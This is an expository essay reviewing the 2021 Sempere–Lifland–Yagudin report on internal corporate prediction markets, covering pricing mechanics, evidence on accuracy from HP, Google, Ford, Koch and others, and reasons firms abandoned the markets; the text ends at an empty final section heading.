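# Why prediction markets inside companies mostly disappointed: the 2021 review by Sempere, Lifland and Yagudin

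## The 2021 report and how a market inside a company works

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed amount if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not, so a contract's price can serve as an estimate of how likely the event is. Public markets take bets on elections and sport. An internal market is open only to a company's employees, who usually play for prizes or reputation, and its questions concern the company's business, such as whether a product will ship on time or how many cars will sell next week. Firms began to try internal markets in the late 1990s. By 2009 over a hundred had run one, according to the economist Koleman Strumpf's introduction to *Corporate Applications of Prediction Markets* (2009), a special issue of The Journal of Prediction Markets.

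Most of these markets did not last. In October 2021 three forecasters, Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland, wrote a report for Upstart, an AI lending platform, on whether it should try one. On 31 December they published it as *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (2021), on their own site and on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, a discussion site about how to do good as effectively as possible. They advised against internal markets but allowed for exceptions. They were much more confident that such markets fail to catch on than they were of any particular explanation. They thought the most likely explanations were clumsy software, the difficulty of writing good questions and social disruption.

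Sempere, Lifland and Yagudin reviewed the academic literature and drew on an interview with an employee of the Russian internet company Yandex, as well as interviews that the economist Tyler Cowen had held with industry and academic experts. They had no new trading data. Several of their hypotheses come directly from posts by Cowen and by Zvi Mowshowitz, an experienced trader. They also drew on their own experience of forecasting. Two of them had given up on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, because they found its interface messy, and Lifland had noticed that he spent more time on such sites than seemed sensible.

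Sempere, Lifland and Yagudin especially trusted an internal Microsoft document, which they considered more honest than the academic studies. The document is almost certainly *Prediction Markets at Microsoft* (2007), a set of slides by Henry Berg, who worked on the company's markets. The title matches, and so does a remark that early adopters did not build markets into their business after the first trials. The slides bear the date of the conference that led to Strumpf's special issue, so Berg probably wrote them for outsiders. That slightly weakens the case for trusting them as a private document.

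Evidence of this sort can establish that companies stopped using their markets, but it is much weaker on why, because firms seldom publish their reasons. Sempere, Lifland and Yagudin acknowledge this. Their report was also slightly out of date on one important case, Google. A note in the posted version mentions that Google had started a new internal market since the report was written, but Google Cloud dates that launch to 2020.

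### Contracts and prices

Yagudin and colleagues explain prices with a contract that pays $1 if a Democrat wins the 2024 US presidential election and $0 otherwise. If p is the probability of a Democratic win, the contract is worth $1·p + $0·(1 − p) on average, or p dollars. If it trades at $0.54, then p = 0.54, which can be read as the market's overall estimate that a Democrat has a 54% chance of winning.

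Traders' self-interest should hold the price there. Someone who believes the true chance is 60% can buy at $0.54 and expect to gain six cents a share, and this buying pushes the price up. Someone who believes it is 45% has the same reason to sell. The price settles once no willing trader sees a gain worth the risk.

All this assumes that the market is reasonably efficient, and Sempere, Lifland and Yagudin concede that modern prediction markets have inefficiencies, "sometimes glaring". In the markets' favour, every contract has a deadline, after which someone rules on whether the event happened (the resolution) and mistaken traders lose. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013), a study of the markets at Google, Ford and Koch Industries, reviews theoretical work on how traders' limited budgets and the lopsided payoffs of low-priced contracts can pull a price away from what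 the typical trader believes. The direction of the error depends on traders' attitudes to risk and on what they know. A price of $0.54 is therefore an estimate, and one should not read too much into the second digit.

Some contracts are bets on a quantity rather than on a yes-or-no question. For a quantity such as the number of Gmail users at the end of a quarter, Google usually asked an expert to divide the possible outcomes into five equally likely ranges and offered a contract on each. Ford's sales contracts paid out in proportion to how many vehicles of a given model the company sold in a week.

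### Two ways to trade

The older mechanism is the continuous double auction, in which employees trade with each other. The market keeps a public list of bids (offers to buy at a stated price) and asks (offers to sell), and a trade happens when somebody accepts one. Google's first market worked this way. An employee could exchange one unit of play currency for a set of contracts, one for each possible outcome. Exactly one contract would pay out, so the set was always worth one unit. If the bids on the separate contracts added up to 1.05, a trader could buy a set for 1, sell the contracts separately and keep the difference, as some Google traders did. Their trades kept the prices of the different outcomes roughly consistent with each other.

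A double auction needs many traders. Suppose the best bid for a contract is 0.50 and the best ask is 0.62. An employee who puts the chance at 56% has no reason to accept either. She could post her own offer, but Chen and Pennock (2012) point out in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* that in a thin market, one with few traders or few trades, this reveals what she knows with little prospect of reward. So she stays out, and the market gets even thinner. Companies run into this problem quickly. At Koch, 57 people placed an average of 220 trades each, but these were spread across at least 1,345 markets, an average of fewer than ten trades per market.

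The alternative is an automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy and sell and that moves the price after each trade. Most company markets had adopted one by 2009. Ford and Koch used software from a vendor, Inkling Markets, and Microsoft wrote its own. All three relied on a rule devised by Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. For a question with two answers, let y be the number of Yes shares that traders hold and n the number of No shares. The program keeps track of a single quantity, the cost function:

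C = b ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

A trade costs whatever it adds to C. The price of a Yes share is e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)), so it rises as people buy Yes and falls as they buy No. The Yes and No prices always sum to 1. The sponsor chooses the constant b, which sets how many shares it takes to move the price.

In a market with b = 100 that opens at 50%, a first employee thinks the chance is 70% and buys Yes shares until the price reaches 70%. A second thinks it is 60% and buys No shares until the price falls to 60%.

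| Stage | Yes shares (y) | No shares (n) | Price of Yes | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 69.3 |
| After the first trade | 84.7 | 0 | 0.70 | 120.4 |
| After the second trade | 84.7 | 44.2 | 0.60 | 135.8 |

The first employee pays 120.4 − 69.3 = 51.1 units for 84.7 shares, or about 0.60 each, because each share costs slightly more than the one before. If the event happens, she collects 84.7 units and gains 33.6; otherwise she loses the 51.1 she paid. At her own estimate of 70%, she expects to gain about 8.2 units. She does best to stop buying once the price reaches her honest estimate, since the next share would cost more than the 0.70 she thinks it is worth.

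The sponsor deliberately pays for her expected gain. In an ordinary betting market one trader's profit is another's loss, so a cautious person should wonder why anyone would take the other side. A sponsor who expects to lose a little removes that worry, and Chen and Pennock describe the loss as the cost of gathering information. *LOPMM* (2026), a paper on market makers for combined bets, gives a general formula that yields the same 8.2. With the closing prices treated as the probabilities of the outcomes, the sponsor's expected loss is b times a standard measure of how far prices have moved since opening, so the sponsor loses nothing when nobody moves the price.

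The sponsor's loss is also limited. With two outcomes and an opening price of 50%, the sponsor can lose at most b ln 2, here about 69.3 units, and only if traders drive the price all the way to the correct answer. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, proved that the loss depends only on the first and last estimates, not on the number of trades. In the example, the sponsor loses 18.2 units if the event happens with the price at 60%, however many employees traded. Where the units are play money that buys tickets in a raffle with a fixed budget, as at Ford, the maximum loss limits how many points the program gives away, and the cash cost is the prizes.

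Berg and Proebsting, who ran Microsoft's markets, call choosing b "a vexing problem" in *Hanson's Automated Market Maker* (2009). With b = 10, moving the price from 50% to 70% would cost 5.1 units, so a casual bet would swing it. With b = 1,000, the same move would cost 511 units, and a well-informed employee might barely move the price. Berg and Proebsting's rule of thumb is to decide how large a bet should push the price to a level such as 99%. If that bet is 1,000 units, b is about 256 in a two-way market that opens at 50%, and the sponsor can lose at most about 177 units. Choosing the size of the bet requires guessing how many people will trade, which is hard for a new market.

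Cowgill and Zitzewitz warn that when few people trade, the price may stay near the opening price the program set. They also warn that an unrealistic opening price lets the first traders win easily, which irritates colleagues who are playing for bragging rights.

If only the top trader wins a prize, traders do best by betting on long shots, which makes prices less accurate. Google and Ford therefore converted winnings into raffle tickets, so that every extra unit of play money was worth the same. Berg and Proebsting found that traders were annoyed when someone with a small balance won the raffle, and sometimes added a smaller prize for the best performer. Koch paid traders nothing and publicised the most successful ones.

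### From what an employee knows to what a manager does

Strumpf's introduction in The Journal of Prediction Markets describes the situation in which an internal market ought to help most. A chief executive must decide whether to keep funding a research project. Her information comes from managers who benefit if the project continues, and their staff have little to gain by contradicting them. Suppose an engineer on the project knows it will miss its next milestone, while a contract on meeting the milestone trades at 0.70. He buys No shares anonymously, and the price drops. His colleagues can push the price further down if they share his doubts, or back up if they know better. The executive sees a price of 0.35 when her briefing had led her to expect about 0.90, so she asks questions and then cuts or changes the project.

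The market doesn't influence decisions if the engineer doesn't bother to trade, if the executive never looks at the price, or if none of her decisions depend on it. In a few recorded cases, a market did influence a decision. Cowgill and Zitzewitz quote a senior Google executive who told a company-wide meeting that the firm had failed for six quarters in a row to hire someone for an important post, and that the betting on this goal had been "extremely harsh". Management had looked into the problem, changed the kind of candidate it wanted, and filled the post that quarter, though six missed targets might have prompted a rethink without any market. The link is more direct at Ford, which stated in a 2011 press release that it had decided against a bike carrier and an in-car vacuum cleaner on the basis of trading. Employees had traded on whether each feature would reach a set level of interest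 in a focus group, so the contracts were closely related to the decision.

Yagudin and colleagues judge the whole exercise by this last link. They argue that the value of a piece of information is the difference between the value of the decision made with it and the value of the decision made without it. In a hypothetical example, a manager can either book a launch campaign now, which will waste $400,000 if the product is late, or postpone the booking for $100,000. She should postpone only if the chance of lateness exceeds 25%, and she believes it is 10%. If the market gives a correct forecast of 20%, she still books the campaign, so the forecast is worth nothing to her. If it gives a correct forecast of 60%, she postpones and saves $140,000 on average.

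A company has to weigh that saving against the cost of the forecast. In Sempere, Lifland and Yagudin's example, 20 employees paid $50 to $500 an hour each spend one to four hours on a market, so a single question costs $1,000 to $40,000 in wages. They roughly guessed that Google's first market as a whole cost $1.5 million, with a range of $50,000 to $15 million.

Some popular questions do badly on this test. Sempere, Lifland and Yagudin note that a better sales forecast does not by itself increase sales, although it can matter a good deal to a manufacturer that holds little stock. A reader on the EA Forum suggested forecasting sales separately under two marketing strategies, which would tie the market price to a choice but would make an unfamiliar tool more complicated. Berg reported that Microsoft's markets on project schedules were extremely accurate, but that project teams had trouble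 finding a use for the results because teams that were on time were not interested and late teams were too busy.

Accuracy and usefulness therefore need separate verdicts. Company markets often beat the official forecast, and academic studies mostly measure that, because a forecast and an outcome are easy to compare. Whether anyone acted differently is much harder to observe. Yagudin and colleagues count accuracy as only part of what an internal market must deliver, and set out four requirements:

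1. The market must be cheap enough to set up and keep running.
2. Its questions must be worth more to decision-makers than they cost to write and forecast.
3. It must attract enough willing traders to produce accurate prices.
4. Its side effects, on morale and on relations between colleagues, must be tolerable.

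## How accurately the company markets forecast

The published record of company markets begins with Gerhard Ortner's 1998 report on a market at Siemens, where staff traded on whether a software project would meet its deadline. Prices indicated that the project would certainly be late, while the company's planning tools still suggested that it could finish on time. Yagudin and colleagues list the trial among the cases in which a market beat the usual process, though it covered only one project.

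Hewlett-Packard (HP) ran a longer series, described by Chen and Plott (2002) in *Information Aggregation Mechanisms*, of 12 markets that each lasted about a week between 1996 and 1999. Eleven were on a product's sales for a month and one was on the size of a staff bonus. The organisers split the possible results into eight to ten ranges and opened a contract on each. They picked traders from marketing and finance who were likely to know different things, and added about five people from HP's research laboratory, who knew little about the products, to increase trading. The markets opened only at lunchtime and in the evening because management did not want them to distract anyone. Each had between 7 and 26 active traders.

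HP had an official forecast for 8 of the 12 events, and the market came closer in 6 of them. That is less impressive than it sounds, because in three of the six the two forecasts were almost identical. For one product HP forecast sales of 1,838 units and the market 1,794, and actual sales were 1,152. Over all eight events the official forecasts missed by an average of 22% and the market by about 20%, and half of that gap comes from one product. Chen and Plott tried several ways of turning prices into a forecast and got p-values between 0.02 and 0.08. (A p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if the market were really no better.)

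The market did better at predicting whether the outcome would be above or below the official forecast. Chen and Plott found that in all eight events, the outcome fell on the side to which traders had given more than half of the probability. Coin flips would have a 1 in 256 chance of doing this. However, the eight results may not be independent, because six of the markets ran in two batches a month apart, and a general surprise in demand could have moved several products at once.

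HP's official forecast was also an odd benchmark for the market. HP used it to set quotas and pay, so it was partly a target. But anecdotal evidence suggests that HP sometimes used the market's results in the official forecast, which would have narrowed the gap between the two.

Berg assesses the accuracy of Microsoft's markets but gives almost no numbers. In the dozen markets on project schedules that he lists, the highest-priced answer was usually correct, and when it wasn't, the correct answer was usually the one next to it. He adds that the existing schedule forecasts were usually inaccurate, so they were easy to improve on. On other subjects, accuracy varied with how much the traders knew and how many took part. Berg liked markets on outside reviews of products, because employees have relevant information, but he found that traders often knew very little about the outside events that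 mattered most to the business. Microsoft did not have enough data to score its markets properly and often had no other forecast to compare them with.

Intel's sales-forecasting system is often listed as a prediction market, although its participants did not trade with each other. Its design borrowed from racetrack betting pools, in which everyone stakes money on outcomes and the winners divide the pool. Midas Oracle's *INTEL BUSINESS CASE* reprints parts of a 2007 article by Jay Hopman of Intel. After about 18 months of pilots, Hopman reported that the system's errors ranged from equal to those of the official forecasts to 20% smaller. The official errors were only a few percent, so a 20% cut would, for example, turn a 3% miss into a 2.4% miss. Hopman also acknowledged that the two forecasts were not independent.

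A later working paper by Gillen, Plott and Shum, *A Parimutuel-like Mechanism from Information Aggregation* (2014), found that the system beat Intel's official forecast 59% of the time. The published version, *A Pari-Mutuel-Like Mechanism for Information Aggregation* (2017), adds that the system was most accurate at short horizons and for direct sales channels. Cowgill and Zitzewitz count 46 combinations of product and period in the Intel data. If the 59% is based on about that many cases, it could easily be due to chance.

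### Google, Ford and Koch

The largest body of evidence comes from Cowgill and Zitzewitz, who obtained trading records from all three firms. Both had ties to Google, which they disclose. Cowgill had helped create its market as an employee, some years before he became an economist, and Zitzewitz was a visiting scientist there for part of 2008.

Cowgill and Zitzewitz mainly wanted to know whether the market beat an expert, and they had to find the expert's forecast in a different way at each firm. At Ford they could use actual expert forecasts, because the company's forecasters issued official figures for each model's weekly sales 11 days before the week began. For six models, they compared these figures with the market's forecasts from just before the release. Ford closely guarded the official figures, so the vast majority of traders could not have copied them.

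Google had no formal forecasts of this kind, so Cowgill and Zitzewitz used the ranges an expert had drawn up for the contracts. With five equally likely ranges, the middle of the third is roughly the expert's median forecast. They compared this with market prices from the first 24 hours of trading, so that both forecasts were made at about the same time.

Koch used ranges for some economic figures. For others, it set a single threshold that the figure was meant to have an even chance of exceeding. In about half of these yes-or-no markets, the threshold was the previous period's value, and Cowgill and Zitzewitz left those markets out because nobody had used judgement to set the threshold.

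The table gives the results from their 2013 draft. The numbers of traders and trades cover each firm's whole programme. A ratio below 1 means the market had the lower mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between forecasts and outcomes. The last column shows the corresponding reduction in the typical (root mean squared) error.

| Firm and subject | Traders | Trades | Observations | Market error ÷ expert error (squared) | p-value | Cut in typical error |
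|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, weekly car sales (2010) | 902 | 9,258 | 78 | 0.742 | 0.104 | 14% |
| Google, demand for products (2005–07) | 1,465 | 70,706 | 257 | 0.727 | 0.00004 | 15% |
| Koch, economic figures in ranges (2008–13) | 57 | 12,655 | 1,330 | 0.924 | 0.002 | 4% |
| Koch, economic figures against a threshold (2008–13) | 57 | 12,655 | 748 | 0.908 | 0.002 | 5% |

The much-quoted 25% improvement comes from Ford and is a reduction in squared error. Squaring makes a miss of 200 cars count four times as much as a miss of 100, so the percentage reduction looks larger than it would for the misses themselves. The market's squared error was 0.742 times that of Ford's official forecast, and the square root of 0.742 is 0.86. If the official forecast was typically out by 1,000 vehicles, the market was out by about 860.

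This result rests on 78 observations of six models over 13 weeks. If the market and the expert were equally good, a gap this large would still turn up about one time in ten. The observations are also probably not independent, since whatever surprised Ford's forecasters about one model in a given week likely affected others.

Google's result is much stronger statistically than Ford's, but its market was compared with weaker forecasts. Ford uses its sales forecasts to plan procurement and production. A Google product manager who drew up ranges for a staff market had much less reason to be careful, and Cowgill and Zitzewitz acknowledge that less effort may have gone into the forecasts at Google and Koch. Ford's market therefore had the most convincing win over serious forecasts, but that win is also the most likely to be luck.

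They also tested how much each forecast added to the other by fitting the outcomes to both at once. At Ford, the market's forecast had a weight of 0.67 and the expert's had 0.38. The expert evidently knew something that the traders did not, and Ford would probably have done better to combine the two forecasts than to replace one with the other. At Google and Koch, the expert's weight was below zero in every comparison, so the expert's ranges and thresholds added nothing useful to the market price.

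When Cowgill and Zitzewitz published the study in 2015, they anonymized Koch as "Firm X", a basic materials conglomerate. The headline result did not change. *Corporate Prediction Markets Work Well* (2015), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes the published text with the same 25% figure and p-value of 0.104. The published abstract mentions an optimism bias only at Google, whereas the draft's abstract also mentioned one at Ford.

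### Optimism and how traders corrected it

A forecast can be more accurate than an expert's and still be wrong in predictable ways. Cowgill and Zitzewitz tested for such errors by checking whether a trader could have made money by following a simple rule, such as always selling contracts on good news.

Such a rule would have worked at Google. Prices there were roughly calibrated overall, meaning that events priced at 70% happened about 70% of the time, but contracts on the best outcome for the company were overpriced by about 10 percentage points. Nearly all of this optimism came from markets on whether projects would finish on time, the outcome most under employees' control, where contracts were overpriced by about 24 points. Markets on product quality and demand showed no clear optimism, and those on outside news leaned pessimistic.

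Project members and their friends made about 10% of the trades, and they were more likely than others to bet on success. Some of them may have been trying to make their projects look good. This fits poorly with the usual argument for internal markets, which is that an engineer who knows a project is late will sell and so lower the price. At Google, the people who corrected prices were mainly knowledgeable employees with less at stake, such as programmers and staff at the main offices. They tended to bet against the biases and earned higher returns.

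Other findings suggest that employees were sincerely optimistic. Recent recruits, most of them straight from university, were more hopeful than longer-serving staff. Prices also followed employees' mood. When Google's shares rose by 2%, contracts on good outcomes traded three to four points higher, but a rise two days earlier made no difference. Real news about a project's prospects should affect prices for longer than that.

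Google's traders also moved prices too far from their starting values. In a market with five equally likely ranges, a contract that had risen from 0.20 to 0.40 was typically about five points too expensive. Cowgill and Zitzewitz had expected the opposite error and remained puzzled by this one. Traders may have overreacted to new information or underestimated the work the expert had put into the ranges.

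Ford's markets on car features had the least accurate prices in the study. Contracts priced below about 0.70 were much too expensive. Features that divided Ford's employees seem never to have won enough interest from the focus groups, yet traders kept giving them a fair chance. A middling price should therefore have been read as bad news for a feature, just as a low price was. These markets were behind the bike carrier and vacuum cleaner decisions, so the clearest link between trading and a decision involves these inaccurate prices.

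The biases at Google shrank with time. In the spring of 2005, contracts on the best outcome were about 20 points too expensive, but this optimism had disappeared by the autumn of 2007. Cowgill and Zitzewitz attribute the improvement partly to learning, since traders with more experience were more likely to sell, and to sell the contracts that had risen too far. They attribute the rest to selection, since people who had done well in one quarter were more likely to trade in the next, and those who had done badly tended to leave.

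Google's market became more accurate partly because weaker traders left. On average, only 36% of the people who traded in one quarter traded again in the next. A sponsor who judged the market by its number of participants would see this as decline. A short pilot also shows a market at its least accurate, before the weaker traders have left.

Ford's sales markets also improved, but over only 13 weeks, and one very inaccurate market in the first week may account for much of the change. Nobody can tell whether the feature markets would have improved, because after about two weeks Ford switched them to contracts that paid out according to the market's own final price. Such contracts reward traders for guessing what their colleagues will think, and Cowgill and Zitzewitz excluded them.

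### Whether thin trading was to blame

Accuracy in these records did not follow the volume of trading, although Strumpf's introduction in The Journal of Prediction Markets states that markets tend to do better with more participants. Google averaged about 260 trades per market, Ford's feature markets 125, Ford's sales markets 32 and Koch's markets 9. Koch had the best-calibrated prices of the four and Ford's feature markets had the worst.

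The pattern within Google is similar. Its optimism bias was negligible in the first few trades of a market and reached about 16 points between the 100th and 200th trade. Only 46 of the 157 markets involved got that far, and staff may have traded most on the projects they felt most hopeful about, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, more trading did not eliminate the bias. The number of traders does not explain the errors at HP either. The market with 7 active traders missed by 10%, two with 12 missed by about 50%, and one with 20 missed by 56%.

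Koch's market is the best evidence that a small market can work. A senior manager chose 58 people with relevant expertise, and all but one of them traded. On average, 97% of those who traded in a given month were also trading two months later. Cowgill and Zitzewitz found hardly any bias in the market's prices, even at the start. The traders also did not favour outcomes that suited the firm's owners. The owners are well known for supporting the Republican party, but the traders underestimated the party's success in the 2010 election season.

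However, 96% of Koch's markets were on outside events, such as the unemployment rate, the price of spandex in China or a presidential election. Some of these already had a futures price or published professional forecasts. A rise in unemployment also wouldn't embarrass a colleague, as a missed deadline might. Koch's record therefore shows that a few dozen committed people can forecast public events well, but not that they could have forecast their own company's projects. Koch's gain over the expert was also the smallest of the three firms, at 4 to 5% of the typical error.

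Thin trading hurt accuracy somewhat where the company set a careless opening price. Ford opened every feature contract at 0.50, and the software's automatic pricing kept early prices much too close to that figure. This bias weakened over the first 25 trades, but serious errors remained. Ford's sales markets and Koch's markets used the same kind of software without this problem, probably because the organisers had chosen sensible opening prices.

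The evidence also has a selection problem. Cowgill and Zitzewitz picked these three firms partly because their markets were among the largest, and a market that attracts no traders leaves no prices to study. Berg says a market can function without a big group, but a big group helps a lot in preventing what he calls "market fizzles". Low participation can therefore end a market without making its forecasts bad. Berg suggested starting with large introductory markets to train a pool of experienced traders for smaller, more important ones.

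### Private information and stronger rivals

Yagudin and colleagues discount the good results partly because a review of laboratory markets found that prices reflect public information much better than private information. This is a serious objection to a tool meant to draw out private knowledge. The finding fits well with the contrast between Koch's prices on public events and Google's prices on its own deadlines.

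HP is a partial counterexample. The organisers deliberately chose people with different pieces of knowledge, such as the plans of big customers, and gave them no public summary to work from. The market's forecast still differed from the official one in the right direction every time. Berg's impression of the schedule markets at Microsoft was similar, though he did not score them. Employees' private knowledge does seem to reach the price, but less reliably than the theory predicts, and least reliably when the people who have it want the project to look healthy.

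Their other reason is that the markets competed against the sales and scheduling methods of about 20 years ago. Companies now have better data-science tools and newer ways of estimating software work, so a market would have to beat a stronger forecast. The old results partly support this. HP's official forecasts missed by 22% on average, which left much more room for improvement than Intel's, which were usually within a few percent.

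A market can still be useful when another forecast is more accurate, because traders can use that forecast too. Ford's traders mostly could not see the official forecast, and the market price and the forecast each contained information the other lacked. A fairer test today would be to show employees the company's best statistical forecast before they trade and then measure whether the market price is more accurate, which none of these trials did.

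## Why companies dropped or ignored their markets

Internal markets usually forecast at least as well as the methods they competed with, so poor accuracy doesn't explain why firms gave them up. People who worked on the markets at Google and Microsoft have described some of the causes, but other explanations, including some of the most popular, are guesses by outsiders.

### What a market costs to run

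The main running cost is staff time, which was between $1,000 and $40,000 a question in the example from Yagudin and colleagues. Whether that is too much depends on the decision. The manager with the launch campaign saved $140,000 when a forecast changed her mind. At $1,000 a question, a company would break even if one question in 140 led to a saving of that size. At $40,000, it would need two in seven. Few changed decisions are on record, which suggests that hardly any market came close to that rate.

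Google's whole first programme cost $1.5 million, at a rough guess, or about $5,600 for each of the 270 markets it ran in the period Cowgill and Zitzewitz studied. A third of those markets were on fun topics meant to attract traders, so each business question would have cost about $8,000. Prizes were minor, at $10,000 a quarter. But the top of the range around the $1.5 million guess is 300 times the bottom, and some employees took part in their "20% time", which Google let them spend on their own projects. If they would otherwise have wasted those hours, the market cost Google very little.

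A market may also take up more attention than the hours spent trading suggest. A trader who reacts slowly to news can lose money at once, whereas a forecaster on a site such as Metaculus can update every other week and lose few points. The trading records compiled by Cowgill and Zitzewitz show little sign that traders were obsessed. Google's traders averaged 48 trades each in two and a half years, and even Koch's committed group averaged about one a week. These are only averages, and they don't show how often people checked prices without trading.

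The complaint about clumsy software is mostly conjecture, based on Yagudin and colleagues' experience with public forecasting sites. They compare markets with Scrum, a common way of organising software work that many people already know. A company that starts an internal market has to teach its staff to think in probabilities and get managers used to looking at prices. That is a real burden, but firms didn't have to build the software. Ford and Koch bought theirs, and Koch's market ran on it for almost five years. Bad software may well have put traders off at other companies.

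Yagudin and colleagues also suggest that a company might drop a market after the trial because nobody noticed that it had improved decisions by 20%. This is a guess too, but Ford's results make it plausible. Its market beat the official sales forecasts by a margin small enough to be luck, and a planner who just followed both sets of forecasts would probably not have noticed the difference.

### Few questions are worth asking

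A question is useful only if employees know something about the answer, managers are unsure what to do, and someone can judge the outcome without dispute. Sempere, Lifland and Yagudin think such questions are hard to write.

Questions about project deadlines illustrate why companies dropped or ignored their markets. One of Google's questions was whether chat would launch within Gmail by the end of the quarter. The engineers certainly knew something about that, but the person writing such a question must decide in advance whether a release to one user in a hundred counts as a launch. The forecast may also have no effect on whether a team that is behind tries to catch up. It might even do harm if the team sees that its colleagues expect it to fail and stops trying.

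Questions about sales are much easier to resolve because the company already counts its sales. Sales and marketing staff also know things that head office does not. The difficulty is finding a decision that the market would improve. Salespeople already have strong incentives to sell as much as they can. A company that plans production around its sales, as Ford does, already pays experts to forecast them, so a market is useful only if it improves on their forecast.

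A precisely worded question can also fail to measure what people want to know. Sempere, Lifland and Yagudin use the example of which party will control the US Senate. The obvious definition of control is holding more than 50% of the seats. In 2021 the Democrats and two allied independents held exactly half, so they did not meet that definition, but the vice-president's casting vote gave them control in practice. A question writer can add a rule for this case but will probably miss the next exception. Traders who lose on a technicality feel cheated and become less willing to trade.

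People who have run company markets say that good questions are hard to write. Any employee can propose a question on Gleangen, the market that Google opened in 2020. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a blog post based partly on conversations with Google staff, most people are terrible at this, and a dedicated team of moderators reviews the questions and amends them where needed. Dan Schwarz, the software engineer who created Gleangen, told Collier in *Behind the scenes*, an interview for the magazine Asterisk, that writing and resolving good questions is one of the major bottlenecks in forecasting generally. He thinks most questions fail because they are trivial, meaning that all good forecasters give the same answer after half an hour of research.

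The questions that suit traders can also conflict with the ones that suit executives. Schwarz and Taylor (2021), in *Creating a prediction market on Google Cloud*, advise companies to start by asking about the next quarter instead of the next year, because people improve faster when they get results sooner. But many of the decisions that most need a forecast depend on events further ahead. Yagudin and colleagues also list the possibility that big companies mostly know what they should do, but struggle to get their internal factions to go along with it. Nobody has tested this, but if it is true, even a perfect question would often make no difference.

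### Inside information

Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, pointed to a different problem, legal risk, when Tyler Cowen asked him why businesses don't use prediction markets more. In his answer, which Astral Codex Ten quotes, the things Google most wanted a probability for were secrets that could affect its share price, such as whether an acquisition would go through. Only a small group knows about such a deal. If the company opens a market on it, "anybody who looks at the auction is now an insider", and Google feared breaking the US rules on inside information.

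Google restricted its market for this reason. Cowgill and Zitzewitz report that it ran no markets on the goals most relevant to its share price, such as revenue from advertising auctions. It also left out some projects that were too secret for a market open to all staff. Even so, the market covered more than 60% of the company's quarterly goals. Cowgill had raised the legal problem at a conference on prediction markets, according to the blog Bayesian Investor.

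This is the best documented of the obstacles, but it explains only why Google's market was less useful than it could have been, not why it closed. It also makes good questions even rarer. Executives would probably value a forecast of total revenue more than any other sales forecast, but it is one of the first that a company's lawyers would forbid. Limiting the market to people who already know the secret would deal with the legal risk, but it could leave only a few traders who have already talked to each other. Koch largely escaped the problem because it is privately owned and asked almost entirely about outside events.

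### Managers and morale

Managers have sometimes closed a market because of what it forecast. Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior management asked for an internal market to be shut down or limited after it predicted problems with a project. One of those projects became a debacle that they expect most of their readers have heard of. They could not name it, so nobody else can check the story or hear management's side.

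Cowgill and Zitzewitz offer three possible reasons, all of them conjecture:

- Without a market, a project's quality may become clear only once customers have seen the product. Executives who expect a disappointing result may prefer to have no earlier measure of it.
- Top management may already have known about the trouble, in which case the market mainly spread the news to everyone else. It may also have cured employees of an optimism that was good for the company, for example because hopeful people work harder.
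- A price showing that an important project was about to fail could itself be inside information. The company would then have to restrict its employees' share trading or tell its shareholders early.

Only the first of these has executives protecting themselves. A company might have acted for the other two even if its managers welcomed criticism.

Google's executives reacted differently to the harsh betting on their unfilled senior post. One joked about being outraged by the "lack of brown-nosing", and they later filled the post. ITBusiness.ca's *Google searches for way to improve business decisions* gives a second case from Cowgill, in which a manager looked into a project whose market price suggested it was behind and found some glitches. Cowgill and Zitzewitz had hoped to get better evidence than anecdotes by randomly choosing which company goals would get a market and checking whether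 those goals did better. But Google had so few suitable goals that only an implausibly large effect would have shown up.

In a Hacker News thread (mfro, *The death and life of prediction markets at Google*), one commenter argued that when executives respond to a price that predicts failure by fixing the problem, the people who bet on failure lose, so they will stay away next time and the price will reflect less information. This could well happen in a long-running contract. It probably did not happen in the hiring case, because Google settled its accounts every quarter and the position had stayed empty for six quarters in a row, so people who bet against the hire in those quarters had already won.

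More generally, Robin Hanson thinks companies avoid prediction markets because they are too politically disruptive, exposing pretences that people in a company rely on. Sempere, Lifland and Yagudin quote his example of a manager who volunteers to run a hiring committee. She is officially looking for the best person for the company, but really wants someone decent who will side with her faction. A market forecasting which candidate would perform best would make it much harder for her to choose an ally. Similarly, a firm that hires consultants largely to save face would rather not see a market price on whether they will help. Markets could also make it obvious that most managers predict the future less well than their confident manner suggests.

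Sempere finds managers' fear of accurate forecasts less convincing than more mundane explanations. Companies willingly buy machine-learning software that forecasts sales and supply chains, and investors have valued one seller of such tools, People.ai, at $1.1 billion. If managers feared accurate forecasts, they should fear this software too. Sempere suspects that prediction markets take too much effort, perform too poorly and apply to too few questions.

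A commenter on the EA Forum replied that forecasting software does not embarrass executives. It replaces human forecasts, so executives no longer have to make predictions that could turn out wrong. Probably only a few people see the output, and the software cannot predict sales under the chief executive's new plan. Someone answered that some of these products do forecast staff turnover and project timelines, which managers are supposed to foresee. That is a fair correction, but it does not answer the point about visibility. A manager can read a software forecast alone and ignore it, whereas Cowgill and Zitzewitz note that Google showed its market's prices on the home page of the company intranet, where every employee could see them.

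Koch's long-lived market fits Hanson's explanation, since it forecast outside events that were nobody's fault. It also fits Sempere's, because Koch had a small group of willing traders and a senior manager who wanted the results. Google is harder for Hanson to explain, because it displayed unflattering prices about its own goals for more than two years. Senior management requested the four shutdowns, although another commenter on the EA Forum suggested that middle managers have the most to hide and that chief executives should therefore welcome a market that shows which teams are failing. There is therefore some evidence that Hanson's account explains particular closures, but much less that it explains why markets are rare.

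There is even less evidence for the worry that markets hurt morale. Yagudin and colleagues list several ways a market might do so: many traders lose, people start to root for their bets instead of for the company, and the prizes look like favours for colleagues who are good with numbers. They give no example of a firm where this happened, and the studies of HP, Google, Ford and Koch did not measure morale. Google's losing traders did tend to drop out, so losing may have discouraged them. But project members there were more likely than others to bet that their own projects would succeed, which does not suggest that betting had turned them against the company.

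### Lost sponsors and unused forecasts

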